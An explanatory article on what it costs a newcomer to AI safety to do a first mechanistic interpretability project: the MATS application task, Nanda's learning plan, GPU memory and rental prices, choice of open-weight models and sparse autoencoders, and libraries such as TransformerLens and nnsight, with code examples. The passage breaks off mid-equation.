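# Why mechanistic interpretability is cheap to teach to newcomers to AI safety

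## What a first interpretability project involves and where its costs lie

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Neel Nanda, who leads the team working on it at Google DeepMind, described it in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin as "using the internals of a model to understand it". Most machine learning research covers only a model's inputs and outputs. People worried about AI safety want to look inside as well, for instance to find out whether a model is lying, and many enter the field through a small interpretability project of their own.

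One such project is the research task that Nanda requires of applicants to his group at MATS, a research fellowship in AI alignment and security. In the round that closed on 29 August 2025, applicants picked an interpretability problem, worked on it for about 12 hours (20 at most), and submitted a write-up of what they learned. They could spend up to two more hours on an executive summary. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists 23 December 2025 as the deadline for the following round. The stages after the task were the same size in both rounds: five weeks online for about 32 people, then 12 weeks in person for about eight of them.

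Nanda hopes to learn something new from each applicant, who should state a hypothesis about a model, gather evidence for and against it, and present the hypothesis and evidence clearly. His task is a small piece of research, whereas the reasoning and coding tests in the general MATS application measure whether someone might be able to do research. For the Winter 2027 cohort, the general application consisted of written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test, with a coding assessment of three to five hours for those who got further on the empirical track.

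Nanda evidently thinks 12 hours is enough for a newcomer's first project. Replying to a reader of Nanda (2025), *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, he wrote that many people who are totally new to the subject spend a weekend on a small project for his application, and that they learn more about whether it suits them than they would from a pile of papers. In one 2025 cohort, five of his eight fellows had arrived with minimal interpretability experience, but all eight had come through a competitive selection, so they are weak evidence of how the typical applicant fares. The 12 hours also exclude general learning beforehand, on which applicants may spend as long as they like, so the figure covers only the project itself, for somebody who is ready to do it.

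### What there is to look at inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its parameters are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. GPT-2 Small, released by OpenAI in 2019 and still used for exercises, has about 124 million parameters. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it.

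Activations are the other kind of number in a model. The model computes them afresh for each input, and most interpretability experiments measure or change them. They carry a lot of information, but a person can't make sense of the raw lists of numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

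The activations have a convenient layout, though. Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 Small). For each token in the text, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small). Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. A layer contains attention heads (also 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small), which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a block of neurons, which works on one token at a time. Each neuron adds $a\,v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is a fixed vector and $a$ is the neuron's activation on the current input (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

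Because the layers pass information by adding to one shared list, a researcher can use a piece of code called a hook to stop the computation at any layer, read or change the list, and let the model continue. This requires having the model's parameters on the researcher's machine, but no special equipment or help from whoever built the model, which accounts for much of the field's low cost.

Four techniques account for a large share of what beginners do with hooks.

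Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects a model's answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and sees whether the answer changes. If it does, that activation carried something the answer depends on. Researchers use patching, among other things, to find circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out an identifiable behaviour.

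A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. It computes $w \cdot x + b$ from the activation vector $x$, and a positive value might mean "this statement is true". A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations in order to change behaviour. Nanda's beginner's exercise is to have a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, run them all through a small model such as GPT-2 Small, and subtract the average activations at a middle layer:

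$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{happy}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sad}}$$

The student then adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream while the model generates text, tries several values of $\alpha$, and has another language model rate how happy the output seems. Adding a vector this way is roughly what a neuron does, except that the student chooses the direction and strength by hand.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to represent the first network's activations using a few active components out of many thousands, in the hope that each component has a meaning. Researchers disagree about whether this step is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that a model's own neurons are easy enough to understand that they can be studied directly.

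These techniques require different preparation. Patching needs a pair of well-chosen prompts. Probes and steering vectors need labelled examples, which a language model can now write. An SAE needs a long training run, so Nanda tells beginners to learn to use one but not to train their own.

### The plan in Nanda's guide

Nanda's guide, last updated in September 2025, includes a timetable that shows what a newcomer would do. He calls mechanistic interpretability "an unusually easy field to learn about on your own" because it has plenty of teaching material, needs only modest computing power, and has short feedback loops, meaning that little time passes between having an idea and seeing a result that bears on it.

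Nanda is not neutral. He describes the field as one of the most exciting in research "in my incredibly biased opinion", acknowledges that many of the guide's links go to his own work, and opens the guide with a notice about his MATS group. But he has watched many beginners, having worked with about 60 fellows according to MATS's page *Neel Nanda*. His claim is also limited to learning the basics. He calls doing research "an inherently difficult thing to learn".

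Nanda's plan has three stages. The student first spends at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours, learning the basics by writing a small transformer from scratch, coding the core techniques, and reading a few papers. Nanda assumes the student already knows some Python and has had an introduction to machine learning. This stage favors breadth, and the student moves on even if the learning feels unfinished. The student then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, taking an hour or more after each one to review what went wrong. After that, the student works in sprints of one to two weeks and decides at the end of each whether to continue, with the default being to drop the project and start another.

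The MATS task is equivalent to a mini-project from the second stage of this timetable, which takes about two days. A student who follows the plan from the beginning will have put in about 200 hours before starting one, more than ten times as long as the task takes. Some people skip ahead, and a weekend project with a language model's help may well be a better introduction than the full month. But "12 hours" and "a month" both describe getting started in interpretability, so it is easy to quote whichever suits the argument.

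Nanda orders the skills by how quickly a learner gets feedback. Writing and debugging an experiment gives feedback within minutes or hours. Deciding which experiment to do next takes weeks to learn, and coming up with good research ideas takes months, so he tells beginners to get their first questions from elsewhere and leave coming up with their own for later. A short first project therefore mostly teaches students how to run experiments, and learning to judge which ones are worth running takes longer.

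The field has also changed in the fifteen months since the guide appeared. Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards problems that bear more directly on safety. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. This gives newcomers a wider choice of projects. Work in Nanda's stream can now involve studying activations, or it can involve reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer and changing a sentence of it to see what happens, which doesn't require hooks.

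### Five costs

A first project can be "cheap" in some ways and not others. It requires hardware, software setup, a research question, waiting for results, and the teacher's time. The student spends money on some of these and time on most. Any of them may also demand little from the student because someone else has already supplied the money or done the work.

The obvious cost is hardware. The steering exercise requires a computer that can run the model, and Nanda suggests starting on Google Colab, an online notebook service, and renting a graphics processor when that becomes too constraining. The student doesn't have to train the model, because OpenAI already paid to train GPT-2, and other companies have paid much more to train later open-weight models. Some of the tools also come already trained. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which put activations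 into words, each consist of two copies of the model under study, trained together through reinforcement learning. That takes a lot of training, but the researchers have released finished autoencoders for popular open models, so a student can start from those.

Larger projects cost more, and institutions often cover the expense. For its Winter 2027 cohort, MATS announced a stipend of $6,400 a month and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, though its application page lists $24,000 in computing for the whole programme. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's own service for safety research on open-weight models. These sums pay for research well beyond a first project, so the cost of entering the field is a poor guide to what the field costs overall.

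Software setup is the time between deciding to do an experiment and being able to run it. Students install a library, usually TransformerLens or nnsight, and work through a tutorial instead of writing all the hooks by hand for each new model. Setup then takes only as long as getting the library and tutorial running, which is far less time than volunteers and researchers spent building these tools.

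The time it takes to find a question is harder to estimate. Learning to produce good ideas takes months, so a beginner left alone with the steering exercise and told to discover something could easily use up the 12 hours before running the first experiment. Nanda advises beginners to extend a published paper or take a problem from a mentor instead, and he gives his own applicants a long list of problems. Whoever compiles such a list does the slowest part of the student's work, and the list, unlike a library, becomes less useful as people answer its questions.

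The wait for each result limits how many mistakes a student has time to make. Nanda thinks a beginner should aim for a new plot every few minutes, and should stop and consider alternatives before launching anything that takes longer than half an hour. Twelve hours is enough time for 144 results if each takes five minutes, but only four if each requires a three-hour training run. Students won't get close to 144 in practice, because reading, thinking and writing take up most of the day. Still, a student who gets results in minutes can correct a misunderstanding of the first plot the same morning, while one limited to four runs may not have time to try again.

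Of everything a first project requires, the teacher's time is what downloads reduce least. Tutorials and language models can do some of the teaching, and Nanda thinks the models struggle to beat experts at explaining the field but often beat novices. Someone still has to read the write-up and judge whether the conclusion follows. In the 12-week phase of his programme, Nanda meets each pair of fellows for an hour and a half a week, which comes to 18 hours per pair, not counting messages between meetings. By then, selection has already removed most of the people who would have needed more time. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now takes fellows himself, says on his MATS page that he finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch how to execute one quickly.

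## Choosing a model and a computer

Downloads take the most off the hardware bill, because the student skips training altogether. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text: two to run the model forward and make a prediction, and four to work backwards and adjust the parameters. Running the finished model takes only the first two. But the larger saving comes from the amount of text. Google trained Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model with about 9 billion parameters, on 8 trillion tokens, which took roughly

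$$6 \times (9 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.3 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. A student who runs 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens each through the same model uses about $9 \times 10^{14}$, or one part in 480 million. Repeating that experiment every minute for 12 hours would bring the total to about one part in 670,000.

Running a model also takes less memory than training it. A common training setup stores about 16 bytes per parameter, which hold its value, the latest adjustment to it and running averages of earlier adjustments. Running the model requires storing only the value, which takes 2 or 4 bytes.

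Training a tiny model takes little compute. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, Nanda suggests that people at a weekend hackathon train a very small model on an artificial task and then work out which algorithm it learned. He considers "a small-ish model that someone else trained" good enough for most other projects.

### Memory and speed

Memory usually decides whether a project will run on a given machine. A graphics processor (GPU) has its own memory, and the whole model should fit inside it:

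$$\text{memory} = \text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters at 4 bytes each, takes up about 0.5 GB. Developers usually release newer models at 2 bytes per parameter, so a model with 1 billion parameters needs 2 GB, one with 8 billion needs 16 GB, and one with 70 billion needs 140 GB. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits would shrink the largest to about 35 GB, but it also changes the activations slightly, so the student is studying a slightly different model.

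The activations for a short prompt take up very little memory. For 50 tokens, the residual stream of GPT-2 Small takes up 1.8 MB (50 tokens × 12 layers × 768 numbers × 4 bytes). In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, it takes up 66 MB at 2 bytes per number.

A beginner who saves every activation for a batch of long prompts can run out of memory even with a small model. Each attention head produces a table of how much every token draws on every other, and the table grows with the square of the prompt's length. In GPT-2 Small, the tables from all 144 heads take up 1.4 MB for a 50-token prompt. For 1,024 tokens, the most the model accepts, they take up about 600 MB, which is more than the model itself.

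Speed has a rule of thumb too. One forward pass, meaning one run of a text through the model, takes about

$$2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

operations. For a 50-token prompt that is 12 billion operations in GPT-2 Small and 7 trillion in a 70-billion-parameter model. GPUs perform tens or hundreds of trillions of operations a second, so either pass should take well under a second, although some experiments, such as patching, repeat the pass many times.

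The rule is too optimistic when a model writes text, because the model produces one token at a time and the GPU has to read all the parameters from memory for each one. An Nvidia RTX A5000, a fairly cheap card with 24 GB of memory, reads about 768 GB a second, so a 16 GB model can write at most 48 tokens a second for a single prompt. But the GPU can use each reading of the parameters for many prompts at once, so a student doing the steering exercise should generate all 32 responses together, which takes little longer than generating one.

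### What the hardware costs in late 2026

The free GPU on Google Colab has typically been an Nvidia T4 with 16 GB of memory. GPT-2 Small and a 4-billion-parameter model both fit easily. An 8-billion-parameter model would fill the card and leave no room for activations, so students who want one usually have to pay a little for a larger GPU. At the start of December 2026, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed 24 GB cards from $0.27 an hour, a 48 GB card at $0.59, and 80 GB cards from $2.09 for an A100 to $4.39 for the fastest H100.

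| Model | Memory for parameters | Operations for 50 tokens | Suitable hardware | Price per hour | Price for 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.5 GB | 12 billion | Free notebook GPU | $0 | $0 |
| 4 billion parameters | 8 GB | 400 billion | Free notebook GPU | $0 | $0 |
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 800 billion | One 24 GB card | $0.27 | $3.24 |
| 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 7 trillion | Two 80 GB A100s | $4.18 | $50.16 |

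Using a 70-billion-parameter model costs about $50, and for many students the inconvenience will be a bigger drawback than the price. The student has to split the model between two cards and start with a 140 GB download, which takes about 19 minutes on a one-gigabit connection. Every later experiment runs more slowly, and mistakes cost more. Runpod bills by the second for as long as a machine is on, so forgetting to turn off two A100s for a week costs about $700.

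Students can't count on prices falling, either. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and rental companies had run out of GPUs to rent on demand. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's rental price at $2.95 by 28 November. Such increases matter to someone renting eight H100s for a month, but they barely affect a project that fits on a card that rents for $0.27 an hour. They don't affect a project on a free notebook, though Google doesn't guarantee free users a GPU.

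Paying a company to run the model is cheaper still, but an ordinary hosted service returns only text, and the student needs activations. One exception is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research project that gives researchers free remote access to the insides of large models. Hosted models are useful for the parts of a project that need only text, such as rating how happy a steered response sounds. *CloudGPU API Pricing* listed one small model, Qwen3.8 Flash, at $0.135 per million input tokens in November 2026. Having it read 1,000 responses of 300 tokens each would cost about four cents.

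### How large a model to choose

Very small models are quick to run and well documented. Nanda's TransformerLens library includes 12 toy language models with one to four layers, and researchers have been publishing tutorials and results on GPT-2 Small for years. A beginner who gets a strange plot from GPT-2 Small can compare it with someone else's to find out whether the code is wrong, which may not be possible with a model released last month.

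The drawback of very small models is that they can't do much. GPT-2 Small continues text but doesn't follow instructions, refuse requests or reason before answering, so newcomers can't use it to study what makes a chat model refuse. Nanda also warns that findings from the simplest toy models can easily turn out to be irrelevant to real ones. Results from small language models may also fail to carry over to frontier models, though this is less of a concern.

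Google DeepMind argues for larger models in the announcements for its two collections of free SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (2024) names hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, as problems that arise only in larger models. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) mentions behaviours that appear only at scale, and its example is a 27-billion-parameter biology model that helped to find a possible route to a cancer treatment. That is an odd example for a safety tool, and the new SAEs weren't trained on that model.

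"Larger" in the first announcement means larger than the toy models used in most earlier SAE research, so it doesn't have to mean 70 billion parameters. A chat model with between 1 and 4 billion parameters will refuse some requests and make up facts, and it runs on a free GPU. For a first project, the step from GPT-2 Small to a small chat model probably matters more than the step from 8 billion parameters to 70 billion. A sensible plan is to learn the techniques on GPT-2 Small, do the project on a small chat model, and move to a larger model only if the small one doesn't show the behaviour being studied.

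### Dense models and the current choice

Nanda's guide also recommends dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, over mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many separate blocks of neurons called experts. A small component called a router picks a few experts for each token.

This design suits companies better than students. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. It does roughly as much arithmetic as a dense model with 3 billion parameters, but at 2 bytes each its parameters take up 70 GB instead of 6 GB. A company with thousands of users loads the parameters once and saves arithmetic on every token it serves. A student running a few short prompts hardly notices the saving, but has to rent an 80 GB card for $2.09 an hour when the dense model would have run for free.

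Nanda objects mainly to this cost and the awkwardness of large models, but the router also complicates the experiments. If the router picks different experts in the two runs of a patching experiment, a neuron that was active in one run may not have been computed in the other, so there is no activation to swap.

The models Nanda named in September 2025 are no longer the newest. His default was Qwen3, because it comes in many sizes, is mostly dense, and lets the user turn reasoning on or off. He considered Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 decent if the project didn't need reasoning, and had heard bad things about Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both mixture-of-experts models. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.5 in sizes of 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters (AINews, 2026). A dense 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 followed in April, and Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 12* (2026) judged it better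 than many mixture-of-experts models that need a similar amount of memory. Google has also released Gemma 4, and by November hosted services were selling access to Qwen3.8 27B.

Dense models are still available, and Nanda's reasons for choosing them still apply. But a beginner gains little from the latest release. It matters more whether someone has already trained SAEs for the model, because SAEs work only on the model they were made for. Gemma 3 is a good choice at 1 or 4 billion parameters, since Gemma Scope 2 covers it. For a project on reasoning, Qwen3 at 1.7 or 8 billion is an alternative. *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals* describes free SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, five of them dense. Qwen3.5 is slightly harder to start with, because it replaces some of the usual attention with a mechanism that needs less compute, so exercises that look at attention heads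 won't work in every layer. The 27-billion-parameter models need 54 GB of memory, and so an 80 GB card, which is hard to justify for a first project unless the smaller models have failed.

### Who paid for the models and the SAEs

These models are expensive to train. Gemma 2 9B took 4.3 × 10²³ operations, which would take about 300,000 hours on one H100 running at 40% of its top speed. At the late-November price, that would cost nearly $900,000, not counting staff, data, failed attempts, or the larger model whose outputs Google used to help train this one. Google used its own chips, so its actual cost was different.

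Google has also given away SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes more than 400 of them, trained on every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Most come in several variants, for a total of over 2,000. Training them took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement gives the amount as about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Both figures work out to roughly 6.5 × 10²² operations, or about $130,000 of H100 time on the assumptions above.

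Storage was a large part of the job. To train an SAE, the team first ran billions of tokens through Gemma and saved the activations. Each token yields 3,584 four-byte numbers at one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, so 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes (a tebibyte is slightly more than a terabyte). The whole project filled about 20 pebibytes, roughly 200 times as much, which would cost over $1.1 million a month to store at Runpod's cheapest listed rate of $0.05 per gigabyte a month. Google presumably pays far less to use its own disks, but no student could afford this at any plausible price.

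Even a single SAE is a lot for a beginner to train. Lieberum and colleagues used eight of Google's TPU chips and needed 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with about 131,000 components. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take just over 24 hours, twice the length of the MATS task. Smaller SAEs on smaller models train faster, but Nanda's advice to use an existing one seems right for a first project.

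For the larger successor, Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters in total. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, don't say how much computing this took, but they cover every layer of Gemma 3 models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also note that a full set of SAEs still takes a lot of computing compared with probes and steering vectors, which a student can make in minutes. Other researchers have used the release. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, draws on it to study how further training changes a model.

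A free SAE still takes up memory on the student's GPU. Its parameter count is about twice the product of its number of components and the length of the activation vector. For Gemma 3 4B, whose activation vectors contain 2,560 numbers, an SAE with 16,000 components takes up about 0.3 GB at 4 bytes per parameter. The largest SAEs McDougall and colleagues released have about a million components and take up over 21 GB, more than twice as much as the model. A small SAE is therefore a better choice for a student using a free notebook.

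These gifts also influence what people study. Google DeepMind said it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research, and a beginner with 12 hours will naturally choose a model that already has tools. Someone also has to pay to train new SAEs for each generation of models, since SAEs trained on Gemma 2 are no help with Gemma 3.

### What a full project may use

The budgets at MATS give some idea of how computing costs rise after the first project. MATS offered each fellow in its summer 2026 cohort $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, enough to run nearly three A100s continuously at Runpod's prices. It offered $8,000 a month for the ten-week autumn cohort, enough for five A100s, and up to $16,000 a month for winter 2027, enough for about ten. GPU prices also rose over this period, but by far too little to explain the increase.

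These are spending limits for many kinds of research, so they don't show what a typical interpretability fellow uses. Running an 8-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB card non-stop for 12 weeks would cost about $540, less than 5% of the summer budget. A fellow could spend the rest on studying larger models, training new ones, or running many experiments at once. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a former fellow who initially struggled to run enough experiments tells newcomers to "use more compute".

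## Choosing a software library

A student who has a model running on a GPU still needs a way to inspect its internal activations. Most people who download an open-weight model only want text from it, and the usual library for running one, Hugging Face's Transformers, is designed mainly for them. An interpretability library supplies ready-made hooks for reading and changing activations, so a first experiment consists of loading a model, running a prompt, storing the activations, changing one of them, and running the model again.

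Here is a miniature version of the steering exercise in TransformerLens, with one happy prompt and one sad one instead of 32 of each:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

# Load the model
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")

# Run two prompts and store every activation
_, happy = model.run_with_cache("I am so happy today")
_, sad = model.run_with_cache("I am so sad today")

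# Subtract one activation from the other at the last token
place = "blocks.6.hook_in"
v = happy[place][:, -1] - sad[place][:, -1]

# Add the difference during a new run
def steer(activation, hook):
    return activation + 4 * v

logits = model.run_with_hooks("This morning I felt",
                              fwd_hooks=[(place, steer)])
```

The name `blocks.6.hook_in` refers to the residual stream as it enters layer 6 (the seventh layer, since Python counts from 0). The last line returns the logits, or scores for every possible next token. To see whether the vector had any effect, the student reruns the last prompt without the hook and compares the scores for words like "great" and "awful".

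### The same job without a library

PyTorch, the framework that nearly all open models run on, has its own hooks, so a student can manage without an interpretability library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) shows the same experiment written in plain PyTorch and in nnsight, the library the paper introduces. The experiment gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10, which makes the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth". The edit takes six lines in plain PyTorch and three in nnsight. The complete programs are 16 and 12 lines long, and saving four lines is not enough reason to learn a library.

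TransformerLens saves more work when the student wants many activations. In plain PyTorch, the student has to look up the name of each part of the model, write a hook for it, choose where to store the result, and remove the hook afterwards. A forgotten hook keeps steering every later run in the same notebook, and running the same cell twice adds the vector twice. TransformerLens removes the hook in the example as soon as the run ends.

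PyTorch's hooks also give access only to the inputs and outputs of a module, which is a named block of the model's code. GPT-2 computes its attention tables partway through a module, so a student who wants to change a table has to rewrite that module. But a student who only wants to train a probe on the residual stream needs no hooks, because Transformers has a setting that returns the residual stream at every layer.

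Coding agents can write a PyTorch hook in seconds, so the typing a library saves matters less than it did. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes a newer interpretability tool, reports that agents could add hooks to it fairly easily. But a hook in the wrong place usually produces a plausible plot and no error message, and a beginner would find the mistake hard to notice. The main benefit of a library is now probably that other people have already tested where its hooks go.

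### TransformerLens

Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, which had an internal tool called Garcon. He recalls in the TransformerLens documentation that when he tried independent research, he found excellent free software for using and training models but very little for studying their internals. He borrowed the core features from Garcon and wanted people outside the big companies to be able to enter the field.

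In his original design, the library converted every model it supported into a single transformer implementation. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* explains that students can therefore run the same analysis code on a different model by changing the model's name. But developers design their models slightly differently, so someone had to rewrite each new design in the library's own terms. When version 2.0 came out in 2024, the library covered about two dozen model families. Meyer reported in *TransformerLens 2.0* that missing models were one of the most common complaints. Many would-be contributors didn't know how to add a model, and those who did had trouble getting its outputs to match the original's.

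Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, instead runs the original Hugging Face code and wraps it in an adapter. The adapter records where that code keeps each standard part, such as the embedding, attention and neurons, and attaches hooks with the same names in every model. Supporting a new model design now requires only a new adapter. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports that the library covers 48 architectures and 9,000 models, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

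DepScope's *transformer-lens* lists a later version, 3.1.0, and development has continued since. The commit log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* shows work on support for splitting a model across several GPUs, which 3.0 lacked at launch, and new adapters that list Claude Fable 5 as a co-author. The contributors test each adapter by comparing its outputs with those of the Hugging Face model, and the outputs of several new adapters matched exactly.

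They often run that test on a tiny stand-in model, though. When they added the adapter that covers Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, they registered the full model as supported but noted that it still needed checking on bigger hardware. The 9,000 models are therefore those that ought to load, and a student should check the project's compatibility table to see whether anyone has verified the chosen model.

For most beginners, a library's teaching material matters more than the number of models it supports. ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety, uses TransformerLens in its interpretability tutorials, which include exercises, solutions and plenty of code to copy. In one tutorial, students build GPT-2 from scratch, and in another they repeat a well-known study of how GPT-2 Small predicts which name should finish a sentence.

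### nnsight and the intervention graph

The main alternative, nnsight, comes from a group at Northeastern University. It works with any PyTorch model, including image generators, and leaves the model's own names in place. Here is the steering edit again, using the vector `v` from before:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

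with model.trace("This morning I felt"):
    model.transformer.h[5].output[:] += 4 * v
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

Layer 5's output is layer 6's input, so this changes the same numbers as the TransformerLens version. The two versions run their code at different times. In nnsight, the student describes the edits inside the `with` block, and the library carries them out as the model reaches each layer.

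Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues based this on what they call an intervention graph. They represent a run of the model as a graph $C = (V, A, E)$, where $V$ contains the values the model computes, $A$ contains the operations that compute them, and $E$ contains the arrows between the two. The student's experiment is a second, smaller graph $C' = (V', A', E')$. Two sets of arrows connect it to the model:

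$$\text{getters} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \text{setters} \subseteq V' \times A$$

A getter passes a value from the model to an operation in the experiment, and a setter puts a result back. In the steering example, a getter takes the output of layer 5, the experiment adds $4v$, and a setter passes the sum to layer 6.

The combined graph can't contain a loop. For example, a student can't use layer 8's output to edit layer 3 in the same run, because layer 8's output depends on layer 3. The student can instead save the value from one run and use it in a second. Unlike the version described in the paper, current versions of nnsight run the student's code directly and pause it until the model has computed the value it needs. The code still has to deal with earlier layers before later ones.

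Writing an experiment as a graph lets a program save it as a file and send it to another computer, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. A value disappears at the end of the block unless the student has called `.save()` on it, and an error may appear only once the model is running. *vLLM-Lens*, written by experienced engineers, calls the approach "challenging to debug".

### Running large models on NDIF

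The other computer usually belongs to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). A student with a free key adds `remote=True` to the `trace` line, and nnsight sends the experiment to a model that NDIF has already loaded. NDIF returns only the values the student saved. Many users can share one copy of a model because NDIF keeps each person's edits separate from the model. Anthropic's Garcon, by contrast, lets researchers run any code, so each needs a separate copy.

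NDIF runs on H200 and A40 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NCSA's *Delta* lists eight machines with eight H200s each and 100 with four A40s each across the whole supercomputer, which NDIF shares with other sciences. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B, an image model, and on-demand loading of other models. NDIF's *Get Started* also lists smaller Llama 3.1 models and DeepSeek-R1 models.

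The 405-billion-parameter Llama shows how much this can save. At 2 bytes per parameter, it takes up 810 GB, which fits on one of Delta's H200 machines. A student renting 80 GB A100s would need 11 of them, which would cost about $23 an hour in total at Runpod's prices, and would have to get them working together.

NDIF's *The Fabric* says the computing is for research and education users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, but *Get Started* describes all the models as open for public use. A student with neither should check whether they are eligible before planning a project around NDIF. Students can't use NDIF to study closed models such as GPT or Claude, and most of the models it advertises date from 2024 and 2025. A 12-hour project also depends on the service being up that weekend.

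There is little reason to use NDIF for a small model, because sending it an experiment adds a roughly fixed delay. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that running remotely was faster than using their own machine only for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF suggests developing an experiment on a small local model and then running the same code on a large one.

### nnterp, SAELens and Neuronpedia

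nnsight keeps each developer's names for the parts of a model. GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.layers`, so code written for one fails on the other. *nnterp* (Dumas) fixes this with a thin layer on top of nnsight that gives every language model the same names and runs quick checks when the model loads. It also includes ready-made versions of common techniques, such as steering and the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's final step to the activations at a middle layer to see which token they make most likely.

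SAELens, started by Joseph Bloom, is a library for working with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). TransformerLens briefly had its own code for inserting an SAE into a model, but Meyer removed it in version 2.0 and directed users to SAELens. A beginner would mostly use SAELens to load one of Google DeepMind's pretrained SAEs.

Neuronpedia is a website where visitors can, without writing code, look up a component of a published SAE, see the texts that activate it most strongly, and try steering a model with it. This is a quick way to decide whether an idea is worth an afternoon of programming. NDIF also has a browser tool, Workbench, for running experiments on the models NDIF hosts. With either tool, students can run only the experiments its designers included.

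### Which one to use

For a first project on GPT-2 Small or a small chat model, TransformerLens is the best default, mainly because of its tutorials. A student should switch to nnsight if the model is too large for the available GPU or isn't a language model, and add nnterp when comparing several language models. SAELens is worth adding only if the project uses SAEs. A student whose mentor uses a different library should use that one instead, because the mentor can spot in a minute an error that would take a beginner all evening to find.

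Speed shouldn't determine which library people choose. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries on a machine with H100 GPUs and concluded that people should choose by features and ease of use. TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and nnsight took 6, probably because TransformerLens was still converting every model to its own format. Activation patching on 32 prompts took about a third of a second in both.

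The exception is a project that generates a lot of text. *vLLM-Lens* describes a tool built on vLLM, a fast text-generation program. In a test where a 30-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 responses while activations from one layer were stored, the tool was 8 times as fast as plain Transformers and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. However, the developers ran the test on the computers they had tuned the tool for, and they found that an upcoming version of nnsight matched its speed on one GPU. The tool also works only on the residual stream. It could save days for someone generating thousands of responses from a large model, but a beginner generating 32 short responses from a small model doesn't need it.

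### How a library can mislead

A library hides details, some of which affect the results. Most confusingly, TransformerLens versions before 3.0 altered a model's parameters by default when loading it.

Before each attention step and each block of neurons, GPT-2 normalises the residual stream. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation to get a vector $z$, multiplies each entry of $z$ by a learned number from $\gamma$, and adds a learned vector $\beta$. It then applies a matrix $W$ and adds $b$. The same calculation can be written with fewer steps:

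$$W(\gamma \odot z + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,z + \big(W\beta + b\big)$$

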